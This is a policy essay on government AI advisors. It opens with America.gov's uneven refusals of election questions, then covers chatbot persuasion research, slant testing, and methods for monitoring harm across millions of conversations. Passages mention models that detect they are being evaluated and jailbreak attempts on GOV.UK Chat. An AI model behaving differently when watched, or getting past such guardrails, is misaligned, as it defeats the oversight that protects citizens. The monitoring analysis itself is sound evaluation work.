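| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Refusals for some users and answers for others |
| 30 September, about 4:45 pm | Answers for a reporter who had met refusals that morning |

The early answers were short and drew on official records. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) quotes several that Associated Press reporters received. Asked about Trump running in 2028, the chatbot cited the Twenty-second Amendment and noted that he had already won twice. Asked about the Pentagon, it used the name Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order the year before to rename it the Department of War. Then it began declining "political questions", and *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) was reporting the refusals by mid-afternoon.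 When Legum asked about grocery prices in the morning, the chatbot gave figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but by the afternoon it refused to answer on the same subject.

According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), the White House responded that day after a question from CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale. It promised that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable information, but neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had changed the settings.

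The next morning Lotz asked who had won in 2020, and the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results." An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won. In Florida, the answer seemed to depend on how the question was worded. AFP got a similar refusal that day, though the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

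### Why outsiders could not find the cause

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz three innocent explanations. A question about an election may be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, so its response varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently, or some users may have received stored answers. The other possibility is that someone changed the instructions or filters.

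| Explanation | What it fits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Different answers on the same morning | Why several outlets got answers at launch and refusals hours later |
| Two models | Different answers for different users | Why refusals came and went, unless the share of questions sent to each model changed |
| Stored answers | Old answers lingering after a change | Where the new answers came from |
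| Changed instructions or filters | Refusals starting and stopping within hours | Why some users still got answers, and what the motive was |

Chance alone is a poor explanation. If the refusal rate had been 50% all along, ten independent questions at launch would all have been answered only about once in 1,000 tries. But no outlet published how many times it asked, and reporters were more likely to write about surprising answers. More than one explanation could also be true. An engineer might have added an instruction to avoid political commentary, which the model then applied inconsistently, and stored answers might have spread the inconsistent results.

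The refusals described the site's own remit, which suggests that they came from an instruction. That instruction could have been there from the start. An older audit slightly supports the idea that the models' own habits were not the cause. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, researchers asked five chatbots, including Gemini and Grok, 50 health questions each in February 2025. The only two refusals came from Meta's chatbot, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected (29 of 50) and Gemini gave the fewest. Both models have changed a great deal since then, and the audit asked about health rather than elections.

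America.gov's builders can script a response to a particular request. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that anyone who types "play Minecraft" gets a version of the video game's closing poem, rewritten to call the player a "constituent". No official page would produce that by accident, so the builders had the means to script an answer about the election, though this doesn't show that they did.

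Many observers suspected political direction. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports Dale's conclusion that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot, and Legum called it censorship. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the episode might be due to chance, but that guardrails could also be aligning answers with the views of the president or his party. The timing and choice of subjects support the suspicion, since a president's impeachment is a documented fact. But the inflation answer and the return of the election answers are evidence against a thorough effort to protect Trump.

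Even proof that somebody had changed the settings would not establish the motive. Government services often avoid politics for good reasons, and a hurried engineer could apply a rule against political topics too broadly. To determine the motive, an investigator would need the dated versions of the prompt and filters, a record of which model produced each answer and whether it was retrieved from storage, and the messages in which staff discussed the change. The operator and its suppliers hold all of this evidence.

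### How far a slanted advisor could move opinion

A chatbot arguing for a political view can shift people's opinions by a few points in one conversation, and sometimes by more. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

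Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but around 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

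The finding about prompts matters most here, because an operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes without the developer's help. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many facts and claims. An official advisor could persuade the same way using only accurate facts that favour one side, and a checker who verified each sentence would find no errors.

These numbers are still a poor estimate of what America.gov could do. The researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to take part, whereas someone asking America.gov about inflation may read two sentences and leave. A four-point shift on a scale of support also doesn't mean that 4% of votes would change. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of a hidden slant. Participants used a liberal, conservative or neutral model to help them form opinions and divide a city's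 budget. Their choices tended to shift toward the model's bias, even when it went against their own party.

An official name could make a slanted answer more persuasive, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. Any effect may be larger on questions about benefits than on political ones, because someone who has just heard of a benefit usually has no view about whether to claim it, while a loyal Democrat or Republican has years of reasons to resist an argument.

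A chatbot built to inform can help voters. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned Californians either a chatbot based on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or the ordinary digital guide. People with the chatbot were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The University of Maryland planned another randomised trial of a voter-information chatbot, with residents of Montgomery County, for the November 2026 midterms.

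### Who may decide what the service says

An elected government has a good claim to direct its own advisor. Voters choose a government to set policy and explain it to the public, and nobody expects a ministry's leaflets to include the opposition's reply. If officials may not instruct the advisor, a private developer whom nobody elected will decide what it says. Some restraint also protects citizens, because a state service that volunteers opinions on elections could do more damage than one that stays silent. On this view, America.gov could properly call the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of War, since an administration may choose the name it uses for a department.

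Citizens can reply that they pay for the service and have to live with its answers. Winning an election gives no one authority over facts such as who won in 2020 or how much groceries cost. The citizens' claim is stronger when they have no other practical advisor, because they can't discover what an answer left out. Trump's own rules partly support this view. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers should not build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It is less clear how far the order restrains an agency that writes its own partisan system prompt.

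Two US Supreme Court cases about government-funded advice help clarify the disagreement. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government bar federally funded family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion. The majority reasoned partly that doctors could tell patients the subject was outside the programme, so silence need not mislead them. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), Congress had funded lawyers for poor people in welfare disputes but barred them from challenging welfare law itself. The Court struck down that limit, reasoning that the lawyers spoke for their clients rather than the government and that a client who lost a funded lawyer was unlikely to find another lawyer.

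A government chatbot is closer to the clinic, since it speaks for the state and nobody has hired it to argue their case. But in both cases it mattered whether people could find elsewhere what the programme withheld. Most users can look up an election result that a chatbot declines to discuss, but a claimant may have no other way to learn about a right to appeal that the chatbot omits without saying so.

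Both positions can therefore accept public limits on subjects, and they conflict mainly over hidden ones. Voters can't hold a government responsible for a choice they can't see. Everyone, including the opposition and the press, can read a ministry's finished leaflet, but a chatbot gives millions of private answers, so its instructions are the nearest equivalent to a public text. This difference answers a defender of government discretion who might object that ministries have never had to publish the drafts and instructions behind a leaflet.

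### Telling an open limit from a hidden slant

A limit is open if users can see it when they reach it. A refusal meets this standard if it names the subject that is off limits and points to somewhere else to ask. By that standard, America.gov's refusal to discuss election results was an open limit, but it looked like something worse because it began suddenly and was applied unevenly.

Publishing the system prompt would expose some slants directly. In February 2025, users of Grok discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised edit and started publishing Grok's prompts. An operator worried that publication will help people get around its safeguards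 could reasonably withhold a few security details. Publishing the prompt also doesn't disclose filters, search weights or training, and outsiders need some assurance that the published prompt is the one in use.

The operator should also keep a public, dated record of changes to the prompt, filters and models, stating the reason for each change and which official approved it. For America.gov, such a record could have shown within minutes whether anyone had altered the settings on 29 September. Without one, the public depends on journalists to notice changes. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that the federal site RealFood.gov invited people to "Use Grok", then changed this to "Use AI" after a reporter asked about the arrangement. Later visitors would not have known which company's model was answering.

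Outsiders can test a chatbot for slant without seeing its instructions by asking pairs of questions that differ only in who they are about. If it states that Bill Clinton was impeached but calls the same question about Trump political, its limit on political questions is not neutral. Testers would have to repeat each pair many times to allow for chance. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) offers a template for testing at scale. It gave six commercial chatbots 15 ordinary questions about voting and five on disputed claims for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, which produced 400 answers per chatbot. Outside groups could run a similar set on an official advisor every week and publish the differences.

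A slant in benefit advice would show up in the direction of the errors. Suppose testers find 60 wrong answers about entitlements, and 45 of them understate what the person could claim. If errors were equally likely in either direction, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 5,000 tries. A system that nobody slanted on purpose might still lean one way, because a model that misses exceptions will often miss the ones that help people. To find the cause, the testers could ask the same questions with the same documents but without the operator's system prompt. If the lean disappears, the prompt caused it; otherwise, they should look at the documents and the developer's training.

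## How to detect harm in millions of conversations

A tester can find 60 wrong answers in about 600 conversations if one answer in ten is wrong, but needs about six million conversations to find 60 dangerous answers if only one in 100,000 is dangerous. A national service handles so many conversations that a mistake too rare for reviewers to notice can still harm someone every 15 minutes.

### How much reading it takes

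If an advisor answers 10 million questions a day and one answer in 100,000 is harmful, it gives 100 harmful answers a day. Staff who read 1,000 random conversations a day would find one about every 100 days, by which time the advisor would have given about 10,000. At five minutes per conversation, this reading would be a full day's work for 11 people.

An operator who checks *n* random conversations and finds no harmful answers can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no harmful answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

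| Clean conversations | Reading time at 1,000 a day | Highest plausible rate | Harmful answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 day | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 month | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 10 months | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer, but a reviewer who doesn't know the childcare rules may well pass a fluent answer that omits an exception. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The rule also assumes that the service stays the same, so the count starts again if the operator changes the model.

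### Reading more where harm is likelier

Reviewers can find rare harm much sooner if they divide conversations by topic, language and risk, and read more from the groups where mistakes are more likely or would do more harm. In the same example, perhaps 1% of the questions concern medicines, refused benefits or violence at home, and 80 of the 100 harmful answers are in this group. Staff who read 900 of these conversations and 100 of the rest each day will find about five harmful answers a week, whereas the same amount of reading previously found one every 100 days.

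The operator then has to weight the results. Each conversation from the high-risk group represents about 111 others, and each one from the rest represents 99,000. Without the weights, the operator would report a national rate of about 1 in 1,400, which is about 70 times too high.

Separate samples help most with languages that few users speak. If 1% of users speak a language, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include about ten in that language. Even if reviewers find no errors in those ten, they can only rule out error rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. If they read 300 conversations in that language and find no errors, they can rule out rates above about 1%.

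This method depends on guessing correctly where the harm is. Staff who have cut their reading of low-risk topics from 1,000 to 100 conversations a day will take ten times as long to find a fault in answers about driving licences. The software that sorts conversations by topic may also file a question about driving after a blackout under licences when it belongs under health. Staff therefore still need to read some conversations chosen at random from all topics.

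### Six instruments

Reading conversations is one of several ways to look for harm. The table lists the main ones.

| Instrument | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | Common errors, including unexpected ones | Rare harm and omissions that reviewers don't notice |
| Fixed questions asked daily | Sudden changes after an update | Anything not on the list |
| Automated graders | Frequent errors in any conversation | Errors that the grader would also make |
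| Complaints | Harm that people notice | Plausible mistakes and people who stay silent |
| Outsiders posing as citizens | Faults the operator overlooks or would rather not find | What real users leave out and what they do next |
| Links to outcomes | Harm from answers that looked right | People who never apply or never seek care |

No accepted standard exists for combining ways of detecting harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. It sorts monitoring into six subjects: whether a system works as intended, runs consistently, serves its users well and openly, resists attack, follows the law, and benefits society. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked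 wrong.

The NIST publication documents these difficulties but does not test solutions. It warns of two problems that apply directly to a government advisor. The first is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. The second is the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easiest to get. For example, an agency can easily count questions and response times, but learning whether a widow claimed the right pension takes much more work.

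### What GOV.UK Chat's 90% means

The Government Digital Service (GDS) evaluates GOV.UK Chat in three ways. Automated tests score each change to the system, experts read conversation logs and try to make the chatbot fail, and software monitors live answers and flags possible problems for staff. Besides groundedness and factual accuracy, GDS assesses whether answers are relevant and given when they should be, include all necessary details, are consistent, and avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content. It calls the last criterion "reputational safety", which could cover both a rude joke and a wrong appeal deadline, although only the wrong deadline would cost a citizen money.

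The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat with progressively larger groups. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes a trial with a dozen users, then one to which it invited 1,000. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions in two later pilots. The accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which GDS attributes to its data scientists' work and better underlying models.

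Assessors score accuracy using expert judgement and automated tools. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false.

The score doesn't measure how serious the failures were, so an answer that omits a minor detail counts the same as one that omits a deadline. It also doesn't measure errors on the GOV.UK page itself or what people did next. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so if the 90% excludes unanswered questions, about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer.

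An average also hides small groups. In the app pilot, GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions. If the 90% figure came from these answers, its margin of error would be about 1.6 points. If the answers were split evenly among 20 topics, the margin for each topic would be about seven points. Even if none of the 1,338 answers had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could have been as high as one in 450.

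The rule of three is less useful for deliberate attacks. GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate answer, and its guardrails stopped them all. If the attempts were random, the rule would put the success rate below about 0.6%. But attackers learn from one another, and someone who finds a working trick can publish it.

GDS also reports that 73% of app users surveyed found the service useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed only 45 survey responses, so figures like these have a margin of error of about 13 points. They also don't measure accuracy, since people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

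At launch, the Government Digital Service announced that live performance matched the pilot, but gave no new score. The service received about 300 questions a day, so four people could have read every conversation. An operator that reads everything while its service is small can learn which topics are risky before it has to rely on samples.

### Graders that share the advisor's mistakes

Only a model that scores another model's answers could review all 10 million conversations a day. The first difficulty is false alarms. If the grader catches 90 of the day's 100 harmful answers but also flags 1% of the good ones, it produces about 100,000 flags, of which roughly one in 1,100 is for a harmful answer. Staff who read 1,000 flagged conversations a day would still find nearly one harmful answer a day, about 90 times as many as they would by reading at random.

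The ten answers the grader misses are harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to look at them. They are likely to be answers the grader would have given itself. Kim and colleagues, who compared leaderboards and found that models often make the same mistakes, also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they shared the mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when they had got the question wrong themselves. An operator that upgrades its chatbot but keeps an old grader may therefore mistake some of the improvement for error.

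The Government Digital Service (GDS) takes a sensible precaution by using graders from other companies. GOV.UK Chat runs on an Anthropic model, while *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the documentation for GDS's testing software, mentions Amazon's Nova models as judges. How much this helps is uncertain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that ratio, if two graders are each wrong 8% of the time, each will miss about 60% of the mistakes the other misses.

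Adding more graders brings less than it appears to. With *n* graders whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the effective number of independent graders is

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

Hossain and colleagues made their main group of ten graders from five smaller models, each given two styles of prompt. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent graders. The three leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Combining leading and smaller models gave more independent evidence, but the three leading models still had the most accurate majority vote on that test, so independence isn't the only thing that matters when choosing graders.

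A different kind of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, since human raters disagreed about some of the cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest having people label a small trusted set of examples, then using it to measure how often the graders are wrong and how often they are wrong together. For a government advisor, that set should include the rare cases that matter most, such as a claimant who works abroad.

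Operators also need to check what a grader's score measures. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025) is a public record of a change to GOV.UK Chat's testing code. The new metric has a model list the claims in an answer and compare each with the source pages. It subtracts points only for claims that contradict the sources, so a claim that the sources never mention counts as faithful. In one test, a bug left the grader without any sources. It marked every claim about applying for a passport as impossible to verify, yet the answer scored a perfect 1.0. A colleague later found the bug and suggested a fix. GDS doesn't claim that its 90% figure relies on this metric, but anyone reading a groundedness score should check whether it counts only claims that the sources support or every claim that they don't contradict.

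### Daily questions and disguised testers

Grading is easier when the right answer is already written down. An operator can ask its service the same 2,000 questions every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. This test would have shown America.gov's sudden refusals on election questions within a day. But the answer key needs updating whenever a benefit rate changes, and engineers may gradually tune the service to the test questions. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly would reduce that risk.

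Outsiders can build such lists too. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, generated more than 22,000 questions, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?", and matched them to official answers on GOV.UK. It tested general-purpose models rather than GOV.UK Chat. They were mostly accurate, but some answers were badly wrong. One model incorrectly gave a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have led a parent to hire a lawyer unnecessarily. Another gave a pregnant woman incorrect advice that a maternity grant was available in Scotland. Instructing the models to be brief, as an operator might in a system prompt, made them less accurate.

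The institute published its questions and code, so anyone can repeat the test on a newer model. Developers can also train on published answers, which would inflate later scores.

Testers who pose as ordinary citizens and use the public app check the whole service, including filters and stored answers that a test of the model alone would skip. They shouldn't announce themselves, because an operator could treat known testers differently. The model might also respond differently to testers, since Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated. A question that contains every relevant fact may give a tester away. It also makes the task too easy, because people who don't know a rule don't know which facts to mention. Testers could take their wording from real conversations whose users agreed to share them.

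### How three faults escaped the tests

Even a developer with many tests can miss a fault for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its model Claude give worse answers in August and September 2025. The faults were in the software that runs the model and were not alignment failures, but users could see only that the answers were worse.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Main correction |
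|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Fix from 4 September |
| Server settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers | Reversed on 2 September |
| Word selection | 25–26 August | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Reversed on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The software tended to send a person's follow-up questions to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict one another.

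Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic was still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

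A calculation with assumed error rates shows why the early stage was hard to detect. If testers normally mark 10% of answers as wrong, and half of all misrouted answers are wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the error rate only to 10.3%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that increase, testers would need to grade about 140,000 answers before the change and another 140,000 after it. When 16% of requests are misrouted, the error rate rises to 16.4%, and testers would need to grade only about 430 answers before and 430 after.

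A government that rents a model also can't inspect the developer's servers. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published in October 2025 by DSIT, the department that includes GDS, lists Claude Sonnet 4, supplied through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Anthropic reports that the routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock. GOV.UK Chat had only test users at the time, and no published evidence shows that the fault affected them. In a service that answers 10 million questions a day, a 0.18% fault would affect 18,000 answers. A daily list of 2,000 questions would include about four affected ones, too few to stand out, so the operator would depend on the developer to report the fault.

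Anthropic responded by making its tests more sensitive, running them continuously on live systems and building better tools for investigating feedback. It also concluded that it still needed users to report bad answers. Many of its users are programmers, who notice quickly when code stops working, but a person who receives a plausible wrong answer about a pension has no similarly quick way to tell that it is wrong.

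### Why the worst-served complain least

Someone who notices bad advice still needs time, confidence and a suitable language to complain, and a claimant may not want to draw an agency's attention. Rao and colleagues' participants warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. Complaints are therefore a biased sample, but they can still reveal patterns if somebody analyses them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems achieve little because they only settle individual cases, as Australia's tribunal did with Robodebt. The American database of suspected vaccine side effects is instead used to look for patterns across reports.

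*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use complaints to find groups that are harmed more often than average. The method compares each group's share of complaints with its share of users, and repeats the comparison as complaints arrive, using a statistical test that limits false alarms. If a group's share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of users, and its members file at most 1.25 times the average number of complaints per harm, then the group is harmed at no less than 1.4 times the average rate (1.75 ÷ 1.25). On records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to fare badly, using only a fraction of the data.

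The method can fail for people who seldom complain. Consider a group that makes up 10% of users, suffers harm at three times the rate of everyone else, and is a quarter as likely to report each harm. It suffers 25% of the harm but files under 8% of the complaints, so it appears better served than average. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reporting rates vary between groups and are difficult to estimate. The method also requires the operator to know who its users are, and the operator of an anonymous service lacks that information.

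Phoning a random sample of users, in their own language, would reach some of the people who never complain. Charities and village health workers could also report problems on behalf of the people they help. A feedback button costs less than either, but it mostly collects the views of people who are confident using the app.

### Following people to the outcome

An answer can satisfy every grader and still lead someone to lose a benefit or arrive at hospital too late. Hospital admissions and rejected claims can reveal such harm, but they reveal some kinds far more clearly than others. Suppose 100,000 people a month claim a benefit and the agency rejects 5,000 of them for a missing document. If the chatbot stops mentioning the document and 300 more people leave it out, rejections rise to 5,300. Chance typically moves that figure by about 70, so the increase stands out. If the chatbot instead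 tells 300 eligible people that they don't qualify, claims fall to 99,700. That drop is hard to distinguish from chance, which typically moves the total by about 300.

Outcome records are therefore most useful for detecting harm to people who act on bad advice, and they work poorly for people who give up. Missed emergencies are hard to count for the same reason. To find people who gave up, an agency could contact a random sample of users who asked about eligibility and check whether they had a valid claim.

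Agencies could ask people on claim forms or at admissions desks whether they consulted the official chatbot and what it advised, so they wouldn't necessarily need to match conversations with medical or benefit files. People forget or misreport, but asking them creates no database of who asked the chatbot what. If claims were rejected more often among people who said they had consulted the chatbot, that would not prove it was at fault, because people with complicated cases may be more likely to consult it.

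### Keeping a comparison group

To learn whether an advisor helps, researchers have to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. Once everyone has it, the second group no longer exists. Comparing the country before and after the launch is a poor substitute, because prices, seasons and benefit rules also change.

Introducing the advisor one district at a time makes it possible to compare districts that have it with districts that don't, until all of them have it. In this invented example, one district gets the advisor in April and another in July. The figures are applications for childcare help per 10,000 families.

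| | District with advisor from April | District with advisor from July |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 100 | 80 |
| April to June | 130 | 100 |
| Rise | 30 | 20 |

Applications rose by 30 in the first district, which had the advisor. They also rose by 20 in the district where nobody had it, perhaps because of a television campaign. The better estimate of the advisor's effect is therefore 10 extra applications, not 30, provided that the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is much safer if there are many districts and a lottery decides the order in which they get the advisor.

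The number of districts matters more than the number of people in them. Neighbours share an economy and a local office, so their outcomes are correlated. If each district has 10,000 people and the correlation is 0.01, the formula for correlated graders gives an effective sample of about 99 independent people per district. A hundred small districts therefore give far better evidence than four large ones with the same total population.

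The comparison can still go wrong. People pass advice to relatives in districts that don't have the advisor yet, which makes its effect look smaller. If the operator changes the model partway through the rollout, the results from later districts measure a different service. For farm advice, the gap between districts' start dates needs to be long enough to include a harvest.

The objection to this design is that it withholds help from people who need it. If an advisor would prevent one serious loss a month for every 10,000 people, making 100,000 people wait three months would allow 30 losses that it could have prevented. The harm from waiting is greatest where people have no other source of advice, which is also where evidence about the advisor matters most. But nobody knows before the trial whether the advisor prevents losses, and it might cause them. Few services can open everywhere in all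 languages on the same day, so some people usually have to wait anyway. Choosing them by lottery is at least as fair as choosing them to suit the supplier. The researchers can also agree in advance to speed up the rollout if early results are clearly good.

If withholding the advisor from some people is unacceptable, an operator can open it to everyone and randomly choose who gets a letter or call inviting them to use it. Suppose 30% of invited people and 10% of the others use the advisor, and the share claiming a benefit is two percentage points higher in the invited group. Using the advisor then raises claims by an estimated 10 points among people who used it because they were invited (2 ÷ 0.20). This assumes that the invitation affects claims only by getting people to use the advisor, so it shouldn't describe the benefit. The estimate doesn't apply to people who would never respond to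 an invitation.

Because the White House opened America.gov to the whole country at once, evaluators can no longer simply compare regions with and without it, but they can still invite randomly chosen people to use it. England has more time, because the NHS plans to introduce its triage tool in stages until April 2028. If the NHS used a lottery to decide the order in which general practices get the tool, it could compare emergency admissions among patients at practices that have it and at those still waiting.

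### Studying conversations without reading them

Most of these instruments require someone to see what people typed. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study conversations without staff reading them. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few people, and has a model write a title and description for each remaining group. Another model removes any descriptions that still contain private information, and analysts see only what is left.

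Clio recovered the true mix of topics in nearly 20,000 invented conversations with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so covering 10 million a day would have cost roughly $4,900 a day at 2024 prices. Clio derives its groupings from the conversations themselves, so it can reveal uses that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts generating spam.

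If the system drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations to protect privacy, it also hides a fault that affects only 30 people. Sampling makes rare harm even harder to find. If 10 million conversations include 100 harmful answers, a sample of 100,000 would contain about one. Clio also groups conversations mainly by subject, so it can put correct and wrong answers about childcare in the same group. It is better at showing an operator which topics to sample than at finding mistakes.

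Its privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, because it relies on models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) showed that private information can be extracted from summaries of this kind. *Urania* (2025) offers a stronger alternative based on *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what analysts see. For every possible published result,

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

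where a smaller *ε* means more privacy and *δ* is a very small allowance for failure. The usual method is to add random noise. In the simplest case, with *ε* = 1 and one conversation per person, a published count is within about three of the true figure 95% of the time. That barely affects a count of 100 but makes it impossible to be sure whether a particular person is in the data.

Urania works with keywords and noisy counts, so its privacy guarantee holds even if a model fails to remove a name. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied it to real conversations with the image generator Nano Banana. The researchers could not view these conversations themselves. This makes Urania practical for studying how people use a service, but it cannot identify one person who received dangerous advice, because it is designed to prevent anyone from identifying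 individuals. An operator still needs a way for people to voluntarily share a conversation when something goes wrong.

### When monitoring becomes surveillance

Records that help an operator find bad advice can also show officials who asked each question. A claimant who wants to obey the rules may ask how many nights a partner can stay before a benefit changes, but a fraud investigator could treat the question as evidence. The people with the most to fear from this often need advice the most. If they stop asking, the samples will no longer include them, which may make the service's results look better.

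The Government Digital Service (GDS) uses a code linked to each person's government login to group their conversations, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the privacy notice for the version it tested in October 2025. GDS stores the conversations for 12 months, even if the person clears them from their phone. It will share data when the law requires it, for example under a court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime.

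According to DSIT, only authorised members of the AI team can see the stored questions and answers, and the software rejects questions that contain telephone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. But a search for such patterns won't catch other details that identify a person, such as being the only midwife on an island.

Other British public bodies have made different choices. *Privacy policy AI assistant trial*, from the government's business advice site, sets a 90-day limit on keeping transcripts. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Virtual Assistant and live chat* allows the council to hold a person's name, contact details and live chat transcript, along with a software rating of the chat as positive, neutral or negative. The rating might help managers spot bad service, but storing it with a resident's name makes it a record of that resident's behaviour.

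The Government Digital Service (GDS) asks GOV.UK Chat users for consent. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) describes three introductory screens, one of which explains how the service uses conversation data. Consent is meaningful when a user can easily search the website instead, but much less so when they have no other practical advisor and must accept the terms or go without.

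Quality checks need only a small part of what an operator might store. If a service handled 10 million conversations a day, staff reading 1,000 a day would see one in 10,000, so a random 1% would give them plenty to choose from. But keeping everything would let the operator find and warn each person who received bad advice because of a serious fault. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations after a few weeks, let people choose to have theirs kept longer, and record every time an official opens one.

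Legislation should also bar benefit and immigration investigators from searching the records, because a promise in a privacy notice is easy to withdraw. GDS can change the terms of its GOV.UK Chat privacy notice, and any change applies immediately to data people have already provided.

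## How to withdraw a faulty version and repair the damage

Once monitoring finds a fault in a government advisor, the operator has to stop the bad answers, and somebody has to help the people who already acted on them. Engineers can sometimes stop the answers in minutes, but helping those people can take years, as repaying Robodebt's victims did.

### Five ways to stop a bad answer

Suppose an advisor starts leaving out the deadline for challenging a refused benefit. The table lists five responses, from mildest to most severe, with rough estimates of how long each takes in a well-run service. A *rollback* is a return to an earlier version or setting.

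| Response | Who can do it | How fast | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a document | The department that owns the page | Minutes to publish, sometimes days to agree the wording | Other answers that draw on the page |
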